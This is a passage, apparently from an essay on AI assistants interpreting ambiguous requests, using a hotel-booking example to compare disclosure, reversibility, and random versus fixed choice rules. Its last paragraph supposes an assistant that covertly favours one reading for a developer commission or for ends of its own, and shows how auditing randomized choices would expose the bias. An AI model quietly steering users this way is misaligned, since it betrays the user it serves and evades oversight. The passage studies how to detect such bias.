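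The record should limit the assistant, not Nadia. If she asks it to swap to Secluded and then to swap back, it should do so, perhaps after mentioning the fees. She may have changed her mind, which she is entitled to do even if it costs her money.

She can use this freedom only if she knows that the assistant made a choice. A short message is enough, such as "I booked a soundproof room in a busy hotel. There is also an empty guesthouse beside a railway, and you can switch until Friday for a small fee." Suppose the fee is 1 and she is equally likely to settle on either room when she reads this. Judged by the intention she then forms, she gets 10 if she keeps the room and 9 if she switches, an average of 9.5, compared with 7 if the assistant books Middling and doesn't tell her. But many people leave a booking as it is, so the right to reverse a choice protects her less than a question beforehand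 would.

Finally, an assistant that may choose between readings could choose for its own reasons. Suppose the hotel with the soundproof room pays the developer a commission. The assistant could side with S every time, and each booking would be as immune from neutral criticism as any other. The same would hold if a trained system had ends of its own that one reading happened to serve. Caprice allows this, but Randomize rules it out, and that may be the best reason to use Randomize in an assistant. If S and F are the only readings, Silent should come up about half the time, so an auditor could check for bias by looking at 100 such bookings. An even-handed assistant would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of booking the soundproof room 70 times or more. A fixed rule that the developer publishes in advance would also let an auditor catch such bias, and it could favour Middling.
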